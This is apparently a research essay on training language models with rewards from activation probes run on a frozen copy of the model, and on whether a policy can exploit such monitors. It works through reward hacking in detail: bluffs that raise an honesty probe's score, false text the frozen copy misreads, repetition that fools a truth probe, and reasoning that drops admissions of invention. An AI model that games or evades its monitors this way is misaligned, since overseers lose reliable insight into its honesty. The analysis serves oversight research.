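# Frozen monitors as reward models: can a policy in training exploit a probe on a frozen copy's activations?

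## Policies, rewards, activations and probes

Developers can train a language model on a score computed from a language model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A small classifier called a probe uses the activations from a reply to estimate one property of that reply, such as whether a claim in it is false. Reinforcement learning then makes replies with good scores more common. This takes far less work than checking every claim against outside sources, but the model may learn to get good scores from the probe without becoming more accurate. Some developers therefore run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed, instead of on the model being trained. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives.

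### Sampling a reply

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, expresses in essentially this form:

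$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $\theta$ the network's weights. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Training adjusts $\theta$, which changes these probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is the whole reply, so the model in training is the policy. A rollout is one complete reply sampled from the model during training, including any written reasoning. For any prompt, the policy spreads its probability over an enormous number of replies, most of them ordinary and some very strange.

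### Activations and probes

A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long, and these vectors are the activations. They can hold information that the model does not put into words. In *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma 3 12B write 256 candidate corrections for each of its factual errors. Using a probe to pick the best candidate beat asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 by nearly 15 percentage points.

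To build a probe, developers start with texts that someone has already labelled, 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. The labels can come from people or, as in Goodfire's case, from a larger model with web search. The developers run each text through the language model, save the activations at some layer, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

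comes out close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. Here $h$ is the activation vector, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes about 0.88. This is a linear probe. Fitting it leaves the language model itself untouched. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the same recipe at Google DeepMind, where they trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings fed into probes that now run in Google's public Gemini products, so the technique is well out of the laboratory.

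A reply has many tokens, each with its own vector $h$, and the probe has to turn these vectors into one number. The simplest way is to average the token scores, but then a single wrong date in a long biography barely changes the result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several alternatives, including taking the highest token score. An attention probe learns another vector that sets each token's weight in the average, so that a few telling tokens can dominate. This seems to help. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), attention probes were significantly better than linear ones at predicting, before the model had answered, whether the answer would contain a hallucination.

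Probes are much less reliable on text unlike their training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that fixing this required new architectures. None of their techniques significantly reduced the success rate of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. These attackers change only the text, while the network and the probe stay fixed. The same is true when a frozen copy scores text it did not write.

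### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for false claims gives three false claims the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two true claims 0.5 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true claim (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Goodfire's probe for false claims reached 0.94 on examples it wasn't trained on.

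Only the order of the scores matters here, not where anyone draws the line between "true" and "false". A case in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how far the two can come apart. The experimenters fitted a probe that gave positive raw scores to problems they classed as derivable and negative ones to the rest. Then they trained the language model further and applied the old probe, unchanged, to the trained model's activations. In ten runs the average score of the underivable problems had climbed to between +2 and +13, so that the original cutoff at zero put the typical one on the wrong side. The derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, however, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. The probe still ranked the problems well, and its yes-or-no verdicts had become close to useless. (That paper speaks of a "frozen probe", but only the probe was frozen. The activations came from the model that had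 been through training.)

AUROC does not measure calibration. A probe is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that of 100 claims it scores at about 0.7, about 70 are false. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but breaks the calibration, because those 100 claims now score about 0.35 while about 70 of them are still false.

Both measures are averages over a fixed set of examples, so they can hide rare mistakes that matter once the score becomes a reward. If a probe ranks one of 10,000 negative test examples above every positive, its AUROC falls by only 0.0001. Such a mistake would go unnoticed, and perhaps wouldn't matter for occasional monitoring. But training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that the test set barely contained.

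### Training on a score

In outline, reinforcement learning on a language model samples several replies to the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the weights to make the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then repeats these steps with new samples from the adjusted model. Methods of this kind are called policy-gradient methods, and they treat the reward as a number attached to a finished reply.

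In one common version, which Lambert calls GRPO (group relative policy optimization), "better" means better than the other replies in the group. Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.21. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly +1.4, +0.5, −0.9 and −0.9. These numbers determine whether training makes each reply more or less likely, and how strongly. Halving all four scores wouldn't change these numbers, so this kind of reward can work despite some kinds of bad calibration. But it depends heavily on the probe ranking the replies to one prompt correctly, which is a narrower test than ranking a mixed set of examples.

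A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the answer. No such simple check exists for helpfulness or factual accuracy, so developers train a reward model, a learned function that scores replies. In the standard method, people compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. A probe on a frozen copy is also a reward model, though a small and unusual one. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, since they also fit their scorer to labelled data. But they expect a probe to be less brittle than the usual reward model, because a full-sized language model can fit a limited set of labels in many wrong ways, while a tiny classifier on existing features has fewer. This argument is sensible, but it concerns the probe's size and would apply equally to a probe on a model that isn't frozen.

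Training with any reward model maximises the model's score, called the proxy reward, which is meant to stand for the quality the developers want, called the true reward. The gap between the two is hard to study because nobody can measure the true reward directly in ordinary training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises a solution from Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judges so that they could measure the "true" score at every step.

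*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes how the true reward typically rises with the proxy at first, then falls while training continues to push the proxy up. This later stage is over-optimisation. It can produce crude outputs, such as the repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters that Lambert mentions, but he also mentions mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. An output is an exploit if it earns a high proxy reward without having the quality that the reward is meant to measure. The mathematical example is more troubling than the others because a reader could miss the problem.

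The standard brake is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference chooses between two replies evenly and the trained policy splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home.

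The penalty is largest when the policy often produces text that the reference would almost never produce, so it works well against gibberish. It is weaker against behaviors the model already shows. Suppose 1% of the starting model's replies contain some phrasing that fools the scorer. A policy that always uses the phrasing, and otherwise writes as before, has moved $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting model. Whether the penalty deters this depends on $\beta$ and on how much reward the phrasing earns.

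### The worry about detectors, and the frozen copy

A probe for false claims or deceptive intentions is valuable mainly as a detector, and the classic objection to training on it predates the experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." This is item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts, meaning thoughts that run against what people want, partly optimises for more aligned thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

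The argument holds even if the model is not trying to fool the detector. A detector can stop firing because the bad thought is gone or because it has taken a form the detector misses, and the training signal is the same in both cases. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to reach. The remark does not specify how the detector's output enters training or which model's activations the detector reads. Steven Byrnes quotes it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), where he uses "interpretability-in-the-loop ML training" for any set-up in which an interpretability tool feeds the loss or the reward. That definition covers a probe on a frozen copy as well as a probe on the policy itself.

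In February 2026, Goodfire argued that the answer depends on how the probe is used in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* says that under the naive method, in which developers update the model by differentiating through the probe, the model "will simply learn to fool the probe". Goodfire's own method computes the reward from a frozen copy's activations. *Features as Rewards*, the company's announcement of the results, says this lets training scale up "without the student learning to evade our monitors", because no gradient can flow through the probe into the student (the policy). The research paper is more cautious. In it, Prasad and colleagues call the frozen copy a mitigation and report that it was effective in their experiment, alongside extra constraints that kept the text natural, but they allow that further optimisation might change this result.

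Goodfire says the student learns to produce "tokens that score well on the probes", not activations that hack them. But a sentence can score well because it is true, or because the frozen copy processes it like a true sentence even though it is false. A student that finds enough of these false sentences has beaten the monitor through text alone. Does freezing the copy prevent this, or does it only block one of the ways training can defeat a probe?

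## What a frozen copy can and cannot see

The answer starts with what each kind of score depends on. As before, $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. Write $\theta_0$ for the frozen copy's weights, usually the policy's own before training. Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ stand for all the activations that a network with weights $\theta$ computes as it processes the prompt $x$ followed by the reply $y$. Let $g$ be a fixed probe, including the rule that turns its token scores into one number. Then

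$$r_{\text{live}}(x,y;\theta) = g(h_\theta(x,y)), \qquad r_{\text{frozen}}(x,y) = g(h_{\theta_0}(x,y))$$

The frozen score does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so a given reply to a given prompt keeps the same score throughout training, even as the policy becomes more or less likely to write it. Two rollouts with the same prompt and the same tokens get the same frozen score, whatever computation produced them.

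Suppose the probe has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, and the copy's activation vector for some sentence is $(1, 0.5)$. The raw score is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. After some training, the policy's own vector for that sentence might be $(0.2, 0.9)$, a shift researchers call representation drift. The raw score from the policy's vector is then −0.5 and the live score is 0.38, while the frozen score is still 0.82.

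Like the frozen score, the live score is a function of the text for any given set of weights, because the same network run on the same tokens computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, where they rebuilt a model's internal states by replaying recorded tokens through it. Monitors trained on the rebuilt states did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the originals. Re-reading a finished reply therefore barely reduces a monitor's performance, and the loss comes from re-reading it with old weights. Before the first update, $\theta = \theta_0$ and the two scores are equal, so a frozen monitor starts out reading the same activations that produced the reply and then falls further out of date as the policy changes.

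A frozen monitor is therefore a reward model built on an old copy of the policy. It measures how the old copy processes the text, which can differ from how the current policy processed it while writing.

### The same sentence from two policies

Suppose two policies both write that cakes normally bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. One "believes" this, in that it also uses the figure when it designs an oven or estimates a bakery's costs. The other writes the false temperature here but gives the right one in every other context. A live probe might tell the two policies apart, but a probe on a frozen copy can't.

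Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced something close to this pair. They implanted false facts, including the baking temperature, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents often achieved all three, though the model still represented blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, differently from true statements. A persuasive system prompt also got the model to use the claims, but it dropped them under pressure and still represented them differently from real knowledge. If a frozen copy of the original Llama gets only the question and the false answer, it returns the same score for the fine-tuned model and the prompted one.

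Better probes won't help with this. Let $B$ be the property of the writer that developers care about, say whether the policy represents its own claim as false. The copy's activations depend on $B$ only through the text, so the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

$$I(B;\, h_{\theta_0}(x,y)) \le I(B;\, (x,y))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose an honest policy answers some question "yes" 70% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. Anyone who reads a single answer and has to guess which policy wrote it, with even odds beforehand, will be right at most 55% of the time. No probe on a frozen copy can beat that figure, and neither can any other scorer that gets only the answer.

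A probe on a frozen copy gives a lie and an honest mistake the same reward if the wording is the same. This matters a great deal if the reward is meant to train honesty, since a frozen "deception monitor" can only detect text that the old copy represents as deceptive. It hardly matters if the reward is for factual accuracy, because whether a sentence is true doesn't depend on who wrote it.

In practice, a monitor may be able to recover from the text most of what it could learn from the original computation. Oldfield and colleagues gave four open models anecdotes in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with a hint about the verdict the user wanted. The monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Monitors trained on the original computation reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Other monitors used the internal states of the same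 model re-reading an altered transcript, such as one with an extra system prompt, and the best of these came within 0.014 of the monitors trained on the original computation. The original computation often helped more when rewording the anecdote changed the correct prediction. These results are somewhat encouraging for frozen monitors, but every monitor in the experiment read a model with its current weights. A monitor that reads a copy hundreds of updates old could do much worse.

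A live probe doesn't directly measure belief either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### A fact that the copy lacks

The copy can also be wrong about facts the policy has learned since the copy was frozen. Suppose developers train the policy on recent news, and it writes that a certain minister has resigned. The copy's training data ended before the resignation and indicates that the minister is still in office, so the probe scores the claim as probably false. Training on that score then makes the correct reply less likely and the outdated one more likely.

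Some evidence suggests that this happens between models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in the output of five models, then tested each probe on text from the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probe's own model. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models. The researchers attribute this to larger models writing true things that a smaller detector lacks the knowledge to confirm.

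Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested more directly for this kind of private knowledge. Using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they predicted whether a given model would answer a question correctly from either its own activations on the question or another model's. Across whole test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, which was too often for a difference to show. Where they disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. If an old copy differs from the trained policy in the way two separate models differ, its score should go out of date faster for facts than for mathematics.

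In Goodfire's experiment the gap was zero at the start, because the policy began as the copy, and reinforcement learning on the copy's scores probably adds few outside facts. The gap grows if developers also train the policy on new documents, or if the policy can search the web and the copy doesn't get the search results. One remedy is to use a different model to read the policy's text. Prasad and colleagues point out that the model supplying the features need not be the one in training, and in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. A larger frozen model would be missing fewer facts, but it would be no closer to the policy's own computation.

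### Written reasoning

When a rollout includes written reasoning $z$ as well as an answer $a$, developers can give the frozen copy both and compute $g(h_{\theta_0}(x,z,a))$, or withhold the reasoning and compute $g(h_{\theta_0}(x,a))$.

Suppose the reasoning $z$ contains the sentence "I can't find a source, so I'll make one up", and the answer $a$ contains a citation. A frozen copy that gets the reasoning reads both the admission and the citation, so the probe has a good chance of detecting that the citation is invented. Without the reasoning, the copy sees only a citation to a paper that may or may not exist. Withholding the reasoning also means that the live and frozen scores no longer match, even before training, because the policy had $z$ in its context when it wrote $a$ and the copy doesn't.

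If the frozen copy is also shown the reasoning, the score covers that reasoning too, so a policy can get a higher score by leaving out the admission while still inventing the source.

Neither choice helps if the decisive step isn't in the text. Oldfield and colleagues mention, as a reason to monitor activations, that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or less faithful to the real computation, or may write none. The step that leads a policy to invent the source might then leave no trace in its tokens. A live probe would at least read the network in which that step happened, while the copy would only process the finished answer with its own weights and might not compute anything similar.

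### Reward models and judges

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has observed that a reward model with a linear head is basically already a probe on the last layer. To build one, developers take a language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and put a single vector $v$ in its place:

$$r(x,y) = v \cdot h^{(L)}_\phi(x,y) + c$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's weights, $c$ is a constant, and $h^{(L)}_\phi$ is the last-layer activation vector at the final token. The reward has the same form as the raw score of a linear probe. The main difference is that fitting a reward model normally adjusts $\phi$ as well as $v$, and uses people's preferences between replies instead of labels for one property.

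Even that difference can disappear, so that a scorer can correctly be called either a reward model or a frozen monitor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger kalomaze froze the open model Qwen3-8B and trained only a linear map on one token's activations at one layer. The training data were pairs of better and worse replies, as for an ordinary reward model, and the trained scorer provided the reward in reinforcement learning.

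Nanda took some comfort from the comparison with reward models, since developers have trained on reward model heads for years without serious harm to interpretability. This is a fair point about frozen copies, but it is much weaker evidence about probes on the policy's live activations, because a reward model is normally a separate network and training the policy doesn't change the reward model's activations.

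Developers also commonly use a language-model judge, which they prompt to grade the reply in words or numbers, sometimes with access to a search engine. The table compares all four scorers, assuming that developers don't update the scorer while the policy trains.

| Scorer | What it reads | What changes during training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on live activations | The policy's own activations | The replies, and the score of any given reply | Anything the policy no longer represents in the way the probe expects |
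| Frozen monitor | An old copy's activations on the reply | Only the replies | How the policy wrote the reply, and facts the copy lacks |
| Reward model with a linear head | Last-layer activations of a separate network, usually fine-tuned on preferences | Only the replies | How the policy wrote the reply, and flaws the human raters overlooked |
| Language-model judge | The text, plus any search results | Only the replies | How the policy wrote the reply, and errors that the judge's activations register but its verdict omits |

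The last three rows have the same entry under "What changes during training", so in that respect a frozen monitor is like a reward model or a judge, even though it is built from the same parts as a live probe.

### Reading another model's text

A frozen monitor can only work if a network's activations carry useful information about text that the network didn't write. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) gave some early reason to doubt this. It argued that the hidden states of the model writing a text hold a rich set of features for detecting hallucination, and that a second model given only the text would not have direct and efficient access to them.

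In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested a second model of this kind, which they call an observer. They gave a frozen Gemma 2 model a source text followed by a continuation written by an OpenAI model. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the final full stop to detect whether the source supported the last sentence. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) On short stories whose endings contradicted them, such as a bald man going for a haircut, it scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. These results are much weaker than those on news, since flagging every ending would already score 0.67 if half of them were contradictory.

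The errors were also artificial, because an OpenAI model had inserted them on request. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may have patterns that natural mistakes lack. They tested only contradictions of a supplied text, so the study doesn't show whether an observer can check claims against the outside world. The cross-model results of Obeso and colleagues are better evidence on that question, since their probes had to find invented entities in ordinary long answers.

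A less prominent finding of the observer study matters more for training: its probe had apparently learned something closer to "this has appeared before" than to "the source supports this". When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe over a million passages of general text, the ones it rated least hallucinated were consistently repetitive, with repeated phrases, quoted posts, and formulaic religious or technical language. When they pushed a small Gemma model's activations in the "supported" direction as it wrote summaries, it hallucinated less than when they pushed the other way, but its rate of repetition rose to 0.84. In the news summaries, text that had appeared before also tended to be supported by the source, so the mistake barely showed. A policy rewarded for a low hallucination score could exploit the mistake by repeating itself, without making its claims better supported.

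### What activations add to a written verdict

O'Neill and colleagues compared their probe with simple measures such as word overlap, but not with a language-model judge. It isn't obvious why anyone should use a frozen copy's activations if they can ask the copy in plain words whether a reply is true. The activations can't contain information that is missing from both the text and the copy's weights, so the only advantage they could offer is making the information already there easier to extract.

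In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear classifier on the model's hidden states beat both the probability of the answer and the probability that the model would call the answer "True". The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This agrees with Goodfire's finding that choosing corrections with a probe gives better results than choosing them by Gemma's own grades.

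These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of using activations. The classifier in *Inside-Out* was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, while the model gave its verdict without such training. Oldfield and colleagues also asked their models whether the hint had changed the answer, and got an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, far below the trained monitors. But a simple statistic, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. The model's output probabilities therefore provided most of the gain over the verdict, without a probe on any hidden layer. This may not hold for long replies, where there is no single pair of answers to compare.

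Probes have another advantage in reinforcement learning, unrelated to hidden knowledge, because they almost never give two replies exactly the same score. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 often gives several replies the same grade, and if every reply in a group gets an 8, none is better than the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. A probe will rank four nearly identical replies, but training will act on that ranking even when the differences are noise.

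## Whether training gradients can reach the monitor

Training changes a network's weights by following a gradient, which gives the rate at which the expected reward rises as each weight increases. Prasad and colleagues claim that no gradient can flow through the probe into the policy. This is true of their experiment, but it would be false under some other kinds of training, even with the probe running on a frozen copy.

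### Two ways to raise a reward

Write the score of a reply as $r(x,y;\theta)$, so that it may depend on the policy's weights $\theta$, as a live probe's score does. For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y;\theta)$$

The weights appear twice in each summand, once in the probability of the reply and once in its score, so the product rule gives two sums:

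$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta)$$

The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ can be replaced by $\pi \nabla \log \pi$. Both sums then become averages over replies sampled from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{text term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta)\big]}_{\text{score term}}$$

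The text term makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score term raises the scores of the replies the policy already writes, without changing their probabilities.

This result is well established. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) adds $\nabla r$ to its update rule for rewards that depend on the parameters. Schulman, Heess and colleagues prove a general version in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). Fel, Kowal and colleagues apply the result to probes in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a later paper from Goodfire.

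Developers who backpropagate through a live probe use both terms. (Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output.) Standard policy-gradient training uses only the text term. It treats the score as a plain number, which programmers call detaching it, and so drops the score term even when the probe reads live activations and the term isn't zero. With a frozen copy, the score term is exactly zero because $r_{\text{frozen}}(x,y)$ does not depend on $\theta$.

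*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual derivation of the policy gradient assumes that $\nabla_\theta r = 0$. This assumption holds for a frozen copy but not for a detached live probe, where training follows only part of the gradient of the expected live score.

The score term can be useful, and Zhang and colleagues kept it on purpose when they trained a language model to grade texts. They rewarded the model mainly for a small squared difference between its expected grade and the correct one. The text term improved the model's written reasoning, while the score term corrected the grade that followed. On the largest model they tried, this beat their supervised baseline by 8.4 points of Pearson correlation. The score term helped because raising the reward for the same reasoning meant moving the grade closer to the correct one. If a probe supplies the reward, an increase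 for the same reply shows only that the probe's reading has changed, because the same reply can't have become more or less true.

The KL penalty is another reward that depends on $\theta$, since it contains $-\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Its score term vanishes on average because the probabilities sum to 1, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = 0$, but no such identity applies to a probe.

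### An honest reply and a bluff

Suppose a policy has two possible replies to a question it can't answer. It can admit this, or it can bluff by making up an answer. A probe for honesty gives the honest reply 0.8 and the bluff 0.3. Let the probability of the honest reply be $\sigma(\ell)$, where $\ell$ is called the logit and starts at 0, so that each reply has probability 0.5. Let one more parameter, $\varphi$, move only the policy's activation on the bluff, so that the bluff's live score is $\sigma(\varphi)$. A score of 0.3 means $\varphi$ starts at about −0.85. The expected reward is

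$$J = \sigma(\ell) \cdot 0.8 + (1-\sigma(\ell)) \cdot \sigma(\varphi) = 0.55$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell} = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.125, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \varphi} = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.105$$

Following the slope on $\ell$ makes the honest reply more likely, as the developers want. Following the slope on $\varphi$ raises the probe's honesty score for the bluff without changing the bluff's text. Backpropagation through the live probe follows both slopes at once. If training continues long enough, the bluff's score passes 0.8, and further training then makes the bluff more likely. A policy that always bluffs and has a very large $\varphi$ gets the highest available reward, close to 1.

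Policy-gradient training estimates the gradient from samples. If the policy writes the honest reply, the slope of the reply's log-probability with respect to $\ell$ is 0.5, and multiplying by the score gives +0.4. If it bluffs, the slope is −0.5 and the product is −0.15. The average is again 0.125. But $\varphi$ doesn't affect the probability of either reply, so the slope of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\varphi$ is zero, and so is the estimate for $\varphi$. This holds whether the probe reads live activations or a frozen copy, so in this example the two kinds of policy-gradient training begin with the same update.

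### A gradient can pass through frozen weights

The phrase "frozen copy" makes it easy to confuse three properties:

- **Fixed weights:** nobody updates the network that does the scoring.
- **A blocked gradient path:** no derivative of the score reaches the weights of the model in training.
- **A constant score:** the same output gets the same score throughout training.

Gradients can pass through fixed weights to their input, so the fixed weights don't support Prasad and colleagues' inference that the gradient path is blocked. Suppose a frozen layer turns an input $(a, b)$ into $(a, a+b)$, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ reads the result. The raw score is $2a - (a+b) = a - b$. The layer and probe stay fixed, but the score still has a slope of +1 in $a$ and −1 in $b$. If a model in training produces $a$ and $b$ as continuous outputs, backpropagation can use these slopes to compute updates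 to the model.

Developers of image generators do this routinely. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, and the picture is a grid of continuous numbers. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) backpropagated the score of a fixed reward model through the finished picture into the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, the reward model predicted how people would rate a picture's looks from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The pictures improved at first, but the generator later collapsed to producing very similar pictures, all with high scores.

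In another test, Clark and colleagues prompted an image generator for a mouse, a dog or a bear and rewarded it when a fixed classifier labelled the picture a cat. The tuned generator mostly kept the shape of the requested animal but gave it cat-like textures, which were enough for the classifier to label it a cat. The gradient passed through the classifier's fixed weights to the generator and indicated which pixels to alter.

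Even when gradients can pass through the scorer, a generator can improve its score by doing what the researchers intended instead of exploiting the scorer. For example, the same researchers used a fixed object detector to penalise people in pictures of a farmers' market. Most of the original pictures had people in the background, but those generated after tuning showed only vegetables.

Preventing gradients from reaching the monitor doesn't stop the policy from exploiting it either. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation are both vulnerable, and proves a lemma that explains why. If nothing restricts the generator, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image. This follows from the objective, however the gradient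 is computed. *GARDO* (2025) also attributes the problem to the imperfect reward model. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) places more emphasis on the training method, specifically on applying the same reward at every generation step. Better training methods may well reduce the damage, but they don't change which image scores highest.

Blocking the gradient path makes training slower. Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement-learning methods they compared against. Schulman and colleagues explain the general reason: the policy-gradient estimator uses only the score's values, while backpropagation also uses its derivatives, and the policy-gradient estimate usually gets noisier as the sampled output gets larger. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), direct backpropagation is more efficient but risks producing pictures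 that score highly but look worse.

For a policy that writes text, this slowness is an advantage of blocking the gradient path. Training doesn't show the policy which small change of wording would fool the frozen copy, so the policy has to write a high-scoring reply before training can reinforce it.

### Sampling blocks the path

When a policy generates text, sampling discrete tokens blocks the gradient. Suppose the policy gives the token "1912" a probability of 60% and "1913" 40%. A small change in the weights might make this 61% and 39%, but the software still samples one token or the other, with nothing in between. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) therefore treats the gradient of any sampling operation as zero.

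Schulman and colleagues draw this as a diagram of arrows. With a frozen copy, every route from the policy's weights to the score goes through the sampled reply:

$$\theta \to \text{token probabilities} \to \text{sampled reply} \to \text{copy's activations} \to \text{score}$$

With a live probe, $\theta$ also affects the score through the policy's activations on the finished reply, even when the sample is held fixed. This dependence produces the score term.

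Developers can remove the block if they want to. A trick called the Gumbel-softmax replaces the drawn token by a weighted blend of all the tokens. It adds random noise $g_i$ to each token's logit $u_i$ and computes

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((u_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((u_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights spread. If two tokens have noisy logits of 1.0 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.993 and 0.007. As *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) notes, the blend is smooth and differentiable at any finite temperature, so backpropagation works. *UniRL* (2025) uses a variant that makes a hard choice when it generates and substitutes the smooth blend when it computes gradients. This lets gradients from later tasks pass through discrete image tokens.

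Someone could do the same with a policy's text and a frozen monitor. The frozen copy would read the blend, and the gradient would pass through its fixed weights back to the policy, as it does with pictures. Goodfire's experiment avoids this because Prasad and colleagues sampled ordinary tokens and trained with CISPO, a policy-gradient method that uses the score only as a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning on text is unlikely to open this path by accident, because doing so would take deliberate work.

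### Reasoning in vectors

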